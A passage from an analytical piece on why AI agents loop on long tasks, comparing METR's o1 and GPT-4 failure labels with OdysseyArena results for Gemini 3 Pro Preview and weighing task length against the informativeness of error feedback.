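These findings show that strong models can still loop, but they don't isolate length as the cause. The version of *OdysseyArena* in which tasks can take more than 1,000 steps doesn't isolate it either. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's success rate on the Python projects fell from 65.8% to 10.0% in that version, but the tasks were also more complex, and a lower success rate doesn't mean that the agent looped more.

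METR's comparison provides some evidence against the second reading. Each model fails mostly on tasks near or beyond the limit of its ability, so the o1 sample shows how o1 behaved on tasks that were too hard for it. If loops always returned on such tasks, they should have been about as common in o1's failures as in GPT-4's. Instead, o1 usually gave up early or made some other mistake, although its harness may have helped it avoid loops.

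Gemini 3 Pro Preview was newer and stronger than o1, yet it got stuck in 28% of the failed OdysseyArena runs that Xu and colleagues examined. The two studies' labels aren't directly comparable because METR allowed only one label per run. The kind of task may also matter more than its length. In the lights puzzle, a failed action returns only a generic message, so the agent has to work out for itself what to try next. Software error messages usually contain more information about what went wrong, which gives a capable model a better chance of choosing a different action.
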